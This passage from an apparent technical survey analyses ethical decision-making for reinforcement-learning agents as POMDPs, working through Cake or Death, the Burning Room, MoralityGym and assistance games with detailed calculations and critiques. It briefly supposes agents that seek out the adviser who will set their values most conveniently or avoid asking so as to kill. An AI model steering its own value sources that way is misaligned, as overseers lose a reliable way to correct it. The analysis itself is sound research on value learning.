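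The Cake or Death model fits this reply closely because the agent never observes a reward. After it bakes or kills, it receives a blank observation and the problem ends. Forging the companion's answer would not help the agent either. If it could make the companion always say "death", it would learn nothing from the answer, and the reward for killing would still depend on the unchanged hidden state.

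The reply applies only to a planner that calculates with the reward function R. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also commonly study agents that have access only to the reward signal. The reply also assumes that the reward function is correct. They agree that giving an agent the right goals and values is an open problem, though they don't consider it insurmountable.

### Solving Cake or Death

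The POMDP for Cake or Death has three states: *cake*, where baking is ethical; *death*, where killing is ethical; and *end*, where the problem is over. The agent can bake one cake, kill three people or ask a companion what is ethical. Baking and killing both lead to *end*, while asking leaves the state unchanged. The agent can observe the answer "cake", the answer "death" or nothing. The companion always answers "cake" in *cake* and "death" in *death*. Baking earns 1 in *cake*, killing earns 3 in *death*, and everything else earns 0. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of *cake* and *death*.

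Abel and colleagues compare three policies:

| Policy | Return if baking is ethical | Return if killing is ethical | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent should ask first, because no policy of any length can earn a higher return in either state. Under Armstrong's corrected rule, asking also scored 2 when the answer was uncertain, so the two designs agree up to this point.

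The agent in this example has the complete model from the start, including how honest the companion is, and only has to learn which of two states it is in. It doesn't learn by trial and error, although the paper's title refers to reinforcement learning.

### How much an answer is worth

Abel and colleagues solve the problem only for even odds and a perfectly reliable companion. The rest of this subsection extends their example with calculations that are not in their paper.

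Let p be the agent's probability that killing is ethical. Baking at once is worth 1 − p, killing at once is worth 3p, and asking is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 3 = 1 + 2p. Without an answer, the agent should bake if p is below 1/4 and kill if it is above. The value of the answer is the difference between 1 + 2p and the better of the two immediate actions:

- if p is at most 1/4, the answer is worth (1 + 2p) − (1 − p) = 3p;
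- if p is at least 1/4, it is worth (1 + 2p) − 3p = 1 − p.

If the agent would otherwise bake, asking helps only when killing turns out to be right, which has probability p and adds 3. If it would otherwise kill, asking helps only when baking turns out to be right, which adds 1. Asking adds the most expected reward, 0.75, when p is 1/4. It adds only 0.5 when p is 1/2, even though the agent is most uncertain there. The benefit depends on how close the agent is to switching between its two actions, and the larger reward for killing moves the switching point from 1/2 to 1/4.

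If asking carries a penalty c, the agent should ask when p lies between c/3 and 1 − c. Delay also reduces the value of asking, but the paper's calculation does not discount the reward that follows the question. If asking takes one step and later rewards are multiplied by γ, asking is worth 2γ at even odds, and the agent should kill without asking whenever γ is below 0.75.

The companion may also be wrong. Suppose each answer is right with probability q, where q is at least one half, and the two states are again equally likely. Following the answer earns 1 with probability q in the state *cake* and 3 with probability q in the state *death*, for an average of 2q. This exceeds the 1.5 average from killing without asking only if q is greater than 3/4. Asking a less reliable companion has no value, because the agent would kill whichever answer it heard. Even after hearing "cake", it would value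 killing at 3(1 − q) and baking at only q.

Because asking leaves the state unchanged, the agent can ask again. Suppose q is 0.7 and the errors in successive answers are independent. One answer is then useless, but two answers of "cake" raise the probability that baking is right to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, enough to make the agent bake. If the agent bakes after two answers of "cake" and kills otherwise, it earns 0.49 on average if baking is right and 3 × 0.91 = 2.73 if killing is right. At even odds, the value of this policy is 1.61, slightly better than killing at once. A planner that considered only one question at a time would miss this policy.

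This result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. A companion with a mistaken opinion will probably repeat it, and then the second answer adds nothing and the agent is back at 1.5.

### Whether the foreseen answer still causes trouble

In Armstrong's sophisticated version of the dilemma, an agent that is 80% sure it will hear "cake" avoids the question. In the POMDP, such an agent must also be 80% sure that baking is right, so it asks, as it would under conservation of expected ethics. In the POMDP, this result follows from Bayes's rule without any extra condition.

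The hidden state is a world in the sense preferred by the reader who objected to Armstrong's example, because it fixes what the companion would say whether or not the agent asks. Another reader of *Cake, or death!* proposed copying the agent's expected probabilities after asking into the case where it doesn't ask. That reader noticed that with several advisers it is unclear which action should supply the probabilities for the others, and suggested that the agent instead keep one distribution over the correct utility function and update it using a model of what the advisers would say, as the POMDP does.

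Treating ethics as a hidden state also handles statements that mix fact and value, although Abel and colleagues do not work through an example. Suppose the hidden state records both which option is right and which is easy, meaning that the agent can make three units of it rather than one. If the agent is certain that a truthful source would say the hard option is right, it must already give zero probability to every state in which the easy option is right. Once it learns which option is easy, it will make one unit of the other, for a return of 1, whether or not it listens to the source, so it has no reason to avoid the statement.

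This success depends on the designers' assumptions that the companion answers truthfully and that no action changes the ethical state. Without the second assumption, a POMDP can reproduce Armstrong's failure. Suppose the model also has a state called *undecided*, in which each cake and each death is worth 0.5, and asking moves the agent from there to the state *cake*. Killing at once earns 1.5, while asking and then baking earns 1, so a correct planner will kill three people without asking. The mathematics of POMDPs allows this model, and the error is in the choice of ethical fact.

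The 2016 LessWrong post *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* shows how the choice becomes harder with more than one adviser. An agent can ask Happy Harry, who will answer "Cake!", or Gory Gertrude, who will answer "Death!". There are 100 Harrys and one Gertrude, and the agent can cause deaths more easily than it can bake cakes. If whoever it asks settles its values, the agent has an incentive to look for Gertrude.

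In an ethical POMDP, Harry and Gertrude cannot both be truthful. If each gives the same answer in every state, as the example suggests, an agent that models them correctly will learn nothing from either. It no longer has a motive to seek out Gertrude, but if it thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right, it will still cause the deaths. The designers could instead define the ethical fact as the majority opinion, which would make cake right whomever the agent asked, but that is an ethical decision the planner cannot make for them.

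Abel and colleagues therefore solve the sophisticated problem for any ethical fact that exists independently of the agent and for which the agent's observations provide reliable evidence. They do not show how to find such a fact or describe it to a machine. Armstrong had been trying to repair the decision rule with constraints on probabilities. Abel and colleagues move the difficulty to the model, where designers can at least see their assumptions.

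### Whether the resulting behaviour is moral

Knoks and Slavkovik examine the proposal in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what terms such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across morality, prudence and other domains. They argue that an agent's behaviour counts as moral only relative to a moral standard, and that in reinforcement learning a separate moral reward function can supply one. An action is then morally right if it belongs to the policy that scores highest on that function.

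Knoks and Slavkovik consider such a function a strength of the 2016 proposal. They contrast the proposal with a Pac-Man agent that learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts. The agent's learned rewards mixed the intended moral penalty with points for playing well. They conclude that there is no principled way to call its behaviour moral or immoral.

Their main criticism of Abel and colleagues is that the agent behaves well only incidentally. The agent asks first because this maximises expected reward, but in their view a policy's morality depends on the moral reward it actually earns and has little to do with expected reward. They also object that the agent finds only one of the morally optimal policies. If baking is in fact right, baking at once is as good as asking and then baking, yet the agent never ranks baking at once as the best plan.

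The second complaint seems weak. The agent doesn't know which state it is in, so if it baked at once, it could be right only by luck. Asking first is the only one of the three policies that is optimal in both states.

The charge that its good behaviour is incidental has more force, but not in the example they criticise. There the only reward is the ethical one, and the agent can ask without penalty and get a truthful answer. It can therefore earn the maximum in every state, so the policy with the highest expected reward is also the morally best one. The two policies can differ when the agent cannot ask. If it then thinks killing and baking are equally likely to be right, it will kill three people, because the expected reward is 1.5 for killing and 0.5 for baking. If baking was right, the agent will have acted wrongly by the standard that Knoks and Slavkovik use. Defending the design requires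 saying that an agent should be judged by what it had reason to believe. Many philosophers would accept this for people, but it means the planner can guarantee only that an action has the highest expected reward given the agent's beliefs, even if the action turns out to be wrong.

Knoks and Slavkovik's final objection, which they consider less important, is that the moral theory in the example is very odd, because it implies that killing three people is morally best in one of the states. They compare it to an agent that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, asks, and follows the answer it gets. They acknowledge that the example may be deliberately comic or may represent only what the agent considers possible. Both readings are plausible, since the dilemma comes from a comedy sketch.

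The example is odd partly because Abel and colleagues include no penalty for choosing the wrong action. Killing three people when killing is wrong scores 0, the same as baking an unwanted cake, so an agent at even odds would kill without hearing the companion's answer. If wrongful killing instead scored −10, killing at even odds would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5, and an agent that could not ask would bake. An agent that could ask would kill only if the answer "death" were right with probability above 11/14, or about 0.79.

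A more lasting difficulty is that the agent represents everything that matters with a single number. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, moral reasons are of different kinds, such as promises and harms, and a good justification shows how they support the overall verdict. An agent with a single reward can offer little justification for an action beyond its having maximised the reward. They think designs with several reward functions do better, but the one they examine ranks its values in a fixed order, so a promise cannot outweigh a person's welfare in one situation and yield to it in another. Abel and colleagues had listed interpretability among their open problems. They suggested that an agent might explain its predictions and how it values the consequences, but knew of no algorithm that could do this in concise, understandable language.

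Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the agent's only goal is to act morally, since most useful machines have other tasks. Designers could add ordinary rewards to R, but R would then mix moral and other considerations, which is what Knoks and Slavkovik criticise in the Pac-Man agent.

### Who supplies the candidates and the evidence

The planner needs a list of possible ethical utility functions, a prior probability for each, and an observation model that gives the probability of each observation if a given function were the true one. Abel and colleagues call the list and the observation model critical components and leave them to other research. The agent could use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to learn from demonstrations, and other algorithms to interpret a trainer's feedback or translate spoken instructions into reward functions. The action "ask" represents all of these methods.

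Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, agrees that the approach does not commit designers to a definite ethical stance, but notes that they must still design the utility functions and ensure that the agent's observations can reveal the ethical behaviour. Designers can get either task wrong. If they leave out the correct utility function, the agent cannot find it, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability from zero. In Cake or Death, a companion who thinks that the agent should neither bake nor kill cannot tell it so.

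A mistaken observation model can be worse than no evidence. Suppose the designers assume that the companion is always right, but the companion is right only 70% of the time. The agent expects asking to be worth 2, but following the answer earns an average of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, less than the 1.5 the agent would have earned by ignoring the companion. The planner cannot detect this error because its calculation is correct for the model it has.

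Abel and colleagues list the choice of companion as an open problem and mention two possibilities. One person could be solely responsible for teaching the agent and accountable for its actions, or the agent could learn many people's preferences and maximise some combination of them. They also warn that an agent may apply what it learned about ethics in one situation to another where it may not hold.

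The prior is perhaps the hardest input to justify, because nobody can measure how likely it is that killing is ethical. One way to avoid choosing a prior is to look for a policy that does well in the worst case. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), part of a recent literature on such planning problems, studies whether some policy can guarantee at least a given expected payoff from every possible initial state. In Cake or Death, asking first guarantees a payoff of 1, while immediately baking or immediately killing guarantees nothing. If the agent cannot ask, its best guarantee comes from choosing at random, baking with probability 3/4 and killing with probability 1/4, which earns 0.75 on average in either state.

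That calculation uses no prior, but the agent still kills three people one time in four, because the worst-case rule counts every candidate, however absurd. Without a prior, the result depends entirely on which candidates are included.

### The cost of planning

A computer can find an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some algorithms also learn, with high probability, to behave almost optimally in an unfamiliar MDP after a polynomial number of interactions. Abel and colleagues take these efficient learning algorithms as a sign that representing ethical dilemmas as MDPs is a reasonable goal. But an agent that cannot see people's desires and beliefs needs a POMDP, which is far harder to solve.

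The difficulty comes from the number of plans, since each plan must specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 3 plans that last one step, 27 that last two, 2,187 for three, about 14 million for four and more than 600 trillion for five. Good planners discard most of these without examining them, but no known method avoids the growth in every case.

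Stenseke (2023) reviews the formal results in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and may take exponential time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Stenseke combines these results with similar ones for causal inference, logic and learning, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He suggests that consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome, may serve better as an ideal than as a procedure for making decisions.

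The undecidability result is less serious than it may appear, because it concerns exact solutions. With a discount factor below 1, rewards in the distant future add little to the return. If γ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 3, everything after the first hundred steps adds less than 0.001, so a planner can ignore it. The remaining finite problem is still intractable in the worst case.

Stenseke himself says that worst-case results are not enough to judge whether reinforcement learning is viable, because much depends on how designers represent the task and what they know about it beforehand. Abel and colleagues hoped that approximate planners could exploit the structure of ethical POMDPs, but left this for future work. The obvious structure is that the ethical fact stays the same while the rest of the state changes.

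That alone does not make planning easy. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) shows that in POMDPs where only another agent's goal is hidden, choosing optimal actions over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the world is deterministic. If a person can easily ignore the assistant's help, however, a simple policy that doesn't plan ahead falls short of an all-knowing assistant by no more than the entropy of the initial distribution over goals, a measure of the assistant's initial uncertainty. This bound might apply to a robot that suggests where to put a box, but it doesn't apply to Cake or Death, because the three people the agent might kill cannot ignore its action.

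Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, considered problems in which the hidden variables are constant or change only deterministically. Each such problem is equivalent to a set of ordinary MDPs, one for every value of the hidden parameter. This also fairly describes an agent with several candidate utility functions and a fully visible environment. Their algorithm handled models with up to 10²⁰ states and came close to the optimal Bayesian policy under suitable conditions. This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a fixed ethical fact can be practical, although the experiments used robot tasks in which the designers could write down the hidden parameter.

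Replacing the prior with a worst-case guarantee does not reduce the computation in general. According to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, the worst-case problem is also PSPACE-complete, as is its approximate version. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and Suilen (2026) found that a range of POMDP classes that are tractable with one environment become PSPACE-complete when the policy has to work in several.

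Abel and colleagues recommended planners that guarantee a result within a known distance of the optimum, so that an agent would never stray far from ideal ethical behaviour. The protection this gives depends on the rewards. In their example, asking is worth 2 and killing without asking is worth 1.5, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.5 could return either policy.

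## The Burning Room and later test cases

In Cake or Death, the agent can ask without penalty, and the answer can only help. The Burning Room, Abel and colleagues' other dilemma, is harder because asking is penalised and the physical actions are risky. The planner therefore has to weigh learning about values against its other objectives.

### A robot, an object and a fire

In the Burning Room, a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether she values the object or the robot more. It can take a short route, but if there is a fire, this route leads through it and the fire destroys the robot with probability 0.7. It can also take a long route that avoids any fire but gives it time to destroy the object, which happens with probability 0.05. Or it can ask the person which matters more, and she answers truthfully. Abel and colleagues based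 the problem partly on a dilemma by Briggs and Scheutz, whose rule-based robot could reject an instruction, though the robot in the Burning Room has no action for refusing.

Each state records five yes-or-no facts: whether there is a fire, whether the robot has burned, whether the object has burned, whether the person prefers the robot, and whether she has the object. That allows at most 32 states. The rewards are as follows:

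| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The object arrives by the short route | 10 |
| The object arrives by the long route | 6 |
| The object burns | −10 |
| The robot burns and the person values the object more | −5 |
| The robot burns and the person values the robot more | −20 |
| The robot asks | −0.5 |

Abel and colleagues introduce the dilemma with a can of soda, which may not justify risking the robot, and a beloved pet, which does. However, their reward function gives the object the same value whether it is a soda or a pet. The robot's only uncertainty about values is whether its own loss counts as −5 or −20.

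They publish these values for three policies:

| Policy | Fire, robot matters more | Fire, object matters more | No fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Always take the short route | −11 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Ask if there is a fire, then follow the answer; otherwise take the short route | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ | 10 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should take the short route if there is no fire. If there is a fire, it should ask whether the robot or the object matters more, then take the long route if the answer is the robot and the short route if it is the object.

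### Recomputing the published values

The calculations in this subsection check the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper. The value of 5.7 for the long route is 0.95 × 6, which omits the penalty of 10 if the object burns. Including it lowers the value to 5.2. The two values for the short route are inconsistent about when the robot earns the 10 for the object. The −11 equals 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which gives the robot the 10 only if it survives, while the 6.5 equals 10 − 0.7 × 5, which gives the robot the 10 even if it burns.

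Even the published values don't support the conclusion if the robot and the object are equally likely to matter more. Without discounting, asking in a fire is worth 5.2 if the robot matters more and 6 if the object does, an average of 5.6, while the long route is worth 5.7 either way. Knowing the answer would raise the robot's expected reward by 0.4, but asking the question lowers it by 0.5.

Let p be the probability that the object matters more. Asking is worth 5.2 + 0.8p, the long route 5.7, and the short route −11 + 17.5p, so asking is best only if p is between about 0.63 and 0.97. Abel and colleagues give no prior for this problem, although they used even odds in Cake or Death. Discounting makes asking even less attractive, and if γ is below about 0.96, asking is not best for any p.

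At even odds, the best policy takes the long route in a fire and the short route otherwise, without asking. It earns 5.7 in a fire, slightly more than asking does, and the same 10 when there is no fire. The paper mentions this policy only in a footnote, along with another that responds to the fire without asking, and omits the values of both on the grounds that the behaviour is uninteresting.

Deciding what happens to the object when the robot burns on the short route can make the rewards consistent. The next table compares the possibilities in a fire, assuming the full penalty for a lost object and no discounting. The last three columns assume even odds, and the robot takes the best route after hearing the answer.

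| If the robot burns, the object | Short route if robot / object matters more | Short route | Long route | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still arrives | −4 / 6.5 | 1.25 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| stays in the room unharmed | −11 / −0.5 | −5.75 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| burns too | −18 / −7.5 | −12.75 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Asking is worthwhile only if the object still arrives and p is between about 0.38 and 0.95. At even odds, its advantage is 0.15, which disappears if γ falls below about 0.97. Without any penalty for a lost object, the lower limit on p returns to 0.63, and the robot should again take the long route at even odds. In the other two rows, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so her answer cannot change what the robot should do.

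All these figures, like the published 6.5, are sums of every reward that applies. But Abel and colleagues write the rewards as a list of alternative cases, which normally means that only one applies. If the robot receives only the first matching reward, asking is never best. For instance, if the object always arrives, the short route earns 10 even when the robot burns, and the person's preference doesn't matter.

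The robot can observe only the person's two possible answers or nothing, so strictly it cannot see the fire, although the asking policy depends on whether there is one. Suppose the robot cannot see the fire and assigns even odds to there being one and to each of the person's possible preferences. With the published values, asking is then worth 6.55 and the long route 5.85. The answer is more useful in this case because a robot that hears "object" will take the short route, which is safe half the time.

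A planner with a complete and consistent model would find the correct policy under any of these interpretations, so none of this counts against using a POMDP. But the description doesn't specify details that determine whether asking about values is sensible, so the example is weaker evidence than it appears for the claim that such a planner asks sensibly.

### Experiments to find out whether experiments are wrong

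Abel and colleagues observe that a large enough penalty for asking would stop the robot from asking, and they consider this especially important for ethical decisions. For example, they write, such an agent would not perform "horrible medical experiments on people" to learn whether the experiments are highly unethical.

This depends on the prior and the stakes, as a calculation (again not from the paper) shows. Suppose each experiment is worth 1 if experiments are permissible and −1,000 if they are wrong. One experiment reveals which is true, and γ is 0.99. If experiments are permissible, the agent can continue indefinitely for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If they are wrong, it stops after losing 1,000. If the agent is initially 95% confident that experiments are permissible, starting has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Refraining is worth 0, so the agent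 experiments.

The agent experiments to gain information. If experiments revealed nothing, each would have an expected value of 0.95 − 50 = −49.05, and the agent would never begin. It starts only because it expects to stop if it learns that it has done something terrible.

The agent refrains from experimenting if its probability that experiments are wrong is above 1/11, or about 9%. Making the penalty ten times larger lowers this threshold to about 1%, but a confident enough agent would still experiment. A harmless source of the same information protects better. If the agent can ask a truthful person at a penalty of 0.5 and wait one step, asking is worth 0.99 × 95 − 0.5 = 93.55, far more than experimenting. The claim is therefore reasonable for an agent that starts with serious doubts about experiments or has someone reliable to ask.

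### The dilemmas as logic programs

The interpretation in which the object always arrives is also the one that reproduces the results in van Otterlo's *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes* (2018). He rewrote both dilemmas in a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities and rewards. A program lists the available choices and the rules of the situation, and a solver finds the choice with the highest expected reward. He wanted people to be able to read the values in a decision system, and he suggested starting from existing professional codes of ethics and using data to fill in the details.

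His version of the Burning Room assigns even odds to whether there is a fire and to what the person prefers. The long route is worth 5.6, the short route 5.625 and asking 7.675. He attributes the differences from the 2016 figures to a minor difference in how he interprets what happens when the robot is damaged, but that interpretation determines whether the robot should ask.

The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of asking. His asking robot first checks for a fire and takes the short route if there is none, whereas the other two choices are the same whether or not there is a fire. A robot that took the long route in a fire and the short route otherwise would earn 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6 without asking. Learning the person's preference accounts for only 0.075 of the advantage, and checking for a fire accounts for the rest.

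In Cake or Death, van Otterlo replaces the three potential victims with seven named people, which raises the value of killing immediately to 3.5 and of asking to 4. When he adds probabilities that particular people like cake, baking is worth 2.455, still less than killing. If asking carries a penalty of 20, the solver chooses to kill. These variations show how easily a programmer can change a readable model, but the even odds about what is ethical are still an assumption.

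His other examples involve no uncertainty about values. A self-driving car must kill either its passenger, for a reward of −30, or three pedestrians and a baby, for a total of −50, and it sacrifices the passenger. In another example, a program decides which researcher may publish an archive's document first. It learns from past cases how strongly factors such as a researcher's citation record predict impact, and this changes its choice, but the reward for impact stays the same. The program has learned more about how to achieve its goal, but nothing about whether impact is a fair basis for giving people access.

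### Larger tasks and recorded behaviour

The first two dilemmas have so few states that they show little about how a method would work in practice, so Wu and Lin (2018) devised three larger tasks in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They didn't want designers to have to anticipate every ethical situation, so the reward function in each task covers only the practical goal. The agent learns the ethics from records of people doing other things, on the assumption that most people usually behave ethically.

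The method estimates from the records how likely people are to take each action in each state. It penalises the agent for favouring an action people almost never take, and rewards an action people strongly favour but the agent neglects. The size of the penalty or reward depends on how far the agent's action probabilities differ from people's.

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a carton of milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, and five of them are crying. The robot earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it, with no reward for comforting a crying baby and no penalty for running into a quiet one. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can often treat the babies better without taking longer. With the adjustment, it hits fewer quiet babies and comforts more crying ones, and it learns the route about as quickly as before.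 It also comforts more babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it learned from, because reinforcement learning lets it plan several steps ahead.

In Driving and Avoiding, a car must avoid collisions in traffic, and the records also show drivers avoiding injured cats. The trained agent hits far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions or in its reward for driving. In Driving and Rescuing, the car must instead drive to elderly people with dementia who are stranded in traffic and pick them up. The trained agent rescues many more of them, but its driving reward is slightly lower.

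All the "human" records came from random movements that Wu and Lin programmed to follow ethical rules. The results are good evidence that an agent can acquire a rule from behaviour directed at other goals, but Wu and Lin didn't test whether real behaviour is ethical enough to copy. The agent has no probability distribution over values. It treats a strong statistical preference as a correct instruction, and it cannot account for the possibility that people share a bad habit or that two different principles explain what they do.

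Wu and Lin's tasks are larger than earlier ones but still small. Grab a Milk has only 100 states, one for each position of the robot. Their method also merges the ethical adjustments with the practical reward, which leaves no separate moral standard for judging the finished policy. Knoks and Slavkovik raised the same objection to the Pac-Man agent.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the moral standard separate from the task reward. The benchmark contains 98 problems based on the trolley problem. The agent moves around a grid towards a goal while trolleys run along tracks, and it can pull levers or push bystanders. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 if it comes to harm, with a small deduction for each step. Norm violations are recorded as a separate moral cost, which researchers can use in training or only in evaluation.

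The moral standard is a ranked list of norms, called a morality chain. A policy receives a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and its overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm has a weight large enough that a small improvement on it, usually 0.01, counts for more than perfect obedience to all the norms below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1.

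In one problem, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can divert it towards three others, or push a single bystander in front of it. The relevant norms are to avoid causing harm by direct personal action and to minimise the number of deaths. Applying their formula to the three options gives these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
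|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The researchers choose how to rank the norms and calculate the moral cost from that ranking, so the benchmark tests how well an algorithm can satisfy a moral standard it is given. The agent never has to work out which ranking is right or decide what to do while in doubt. Because the best action depends on the ranking, the scenario would be a natural test for an agent that was unsure which norm mattered more, if the ranking were not fixed in advance.

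Rosen and colleagues report results for a random agent and four learning agents across 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. Two of the learning agents used algorithms designed to respect safety constraints. An ordinary learning algorithm trained on the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost scored highest in all 14 cases, ranging from 0.786 to 0.996. The same algorithm trained on the task reward alone scored below the random agent in 12 cases. One of the constrained algorithms scored between 0.470 and 0.906, while the other scored below the random agent in 13 cases.

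Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning often fail when norms conflict. The constrained algorithms they tested did often fail, but the simple penalty succeeded, which suggests that much of the difficulty disappears once designers know how the norms rank and can turn that ranking into a reward. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In one scenario that involves self-sacrifice, the random agent scores 0.955 and the better of the constrained algorithms scores 0.849, probably because an agent moving at random seldom pushes anyone and the norm against personal harm has nearly all the weight.

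They acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force. The weights also mean that some large differences barely affect the score. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, letting five people die instead of three lowers the score by only 0.002.

### Larger tests that keep the uncertainty

A few later tests do include uncertainty about values. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) also uses trolley problems on a grid, but its agents divide their credence among rival ethical theories. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a task in which a person and a robot repair two broken devices, and neither can see the whole environment. For one repair, the person must fetch a component, and then both must work on the device at the same time.

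The robot starts with two candidates for the person's reward function, each with probability 0.5, and a policy that she would follow under each. The model has 2,304 states, 72 times as many as the Burning Room, 49 combinations of actions, and 5,400 combinations of observations. The robot can always see where the person is, so her movements can give it evidence of what she wants while they work.

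## Learning from a person who knows the goal: assistance games since 2016

In Cake or Death, the agent learns about ethics through an action called "ask", which returns a truthful answer and has no other effect. A household robot would instead learn about its owner mostly from her behaviour, such as when she dusts a box, carries it upstairs, or shouts when the robot picks it up. She may also behave differently because she knows the robot is watching. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game, in which a person knows the reward function, an agent does not, and both earn the same reward.

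Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the standard definition of an assistance game in their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They identified two problems with having a robot infer a person's reward function by watching her and then adopt it. First, if she wants coffee every morning, the robot would seek coffee for itself. Its objective should always be to earn reward for her, and watching should only improve its estimate of what that involves. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as efficiently as she would alone, but someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do if the pot has stayed on the hot plate too long.

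### One reward function for two players

The game has a set of states S, a set of actions for the person and another for the robot, and a set Θ of possible values for a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions and θ. The initial state and θ are drawn from a distribution P₀(s, θ), and the transition probabilities and discount factor work as in an MDP. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees the value of θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. The robot does not see the reward. Since both players receive the same reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, and the designers don't have to add either as a separate goal.

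The user's goal was also hidden from Fern and colleagues' earlier computer assistant, but they modelled the user as part of the environment. In their model, the user's actions are evidence about the goal, though the user never chooses an action to inform the assistant.

General algorithms for cooperative games in which each player has private information take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

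The number of choices at each step is still large. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for her alone. The calculation also assumes that the two players can agree on a joint plan before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan, though they think it might help in training people to teach.

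### Why a teacher should not act as an expert would

The office-supplies example also shows how teaching differs from performing. As before, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and she makes two items before the robot makes its batch. An expert working alone would make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each.

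Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are then worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot's mixed batch is worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. In general, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give these limits for the best pair of policies.

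Averaged over all values of θ, the improvement is only 25/92, or about 0.27 on a total of 69, because most people in this game have strong enough preferences for the expert's demonstration to work. Teaching matters more when a single demonstration has to convey several things. In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had one program steer a robot around a grid while another inferred the rewards. The expert policy went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the learner learned little about the rest of the grid. A policy designed to teach visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either three or ten features to learn, the teaching policy left the robot with less regret, meaning its reward fell less far short of what it could have earned if it had known the true rewards.

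The "person" in these simulations was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cautions that real people may find it easier to perform a task well than to teach it optimally, since a good teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. The robot's designers must therefore guess whether its owner will teach or just do the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal robot, which reads every action as ordinary expert behaviour, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that the person is teaching. It proves that in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a person who is teaching does better than a pedagogic robot with a person who is not. If the designers can't tell whether the person will teach, this is a reason to build the literal robot.

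The definition also assumes that the person knows θ, but people do not always know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its model, the robot helps someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns her own preferences from the rewards she receives. Methods that treat her early choices as settled preferences can fail.

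### Inferring first or planning throughout

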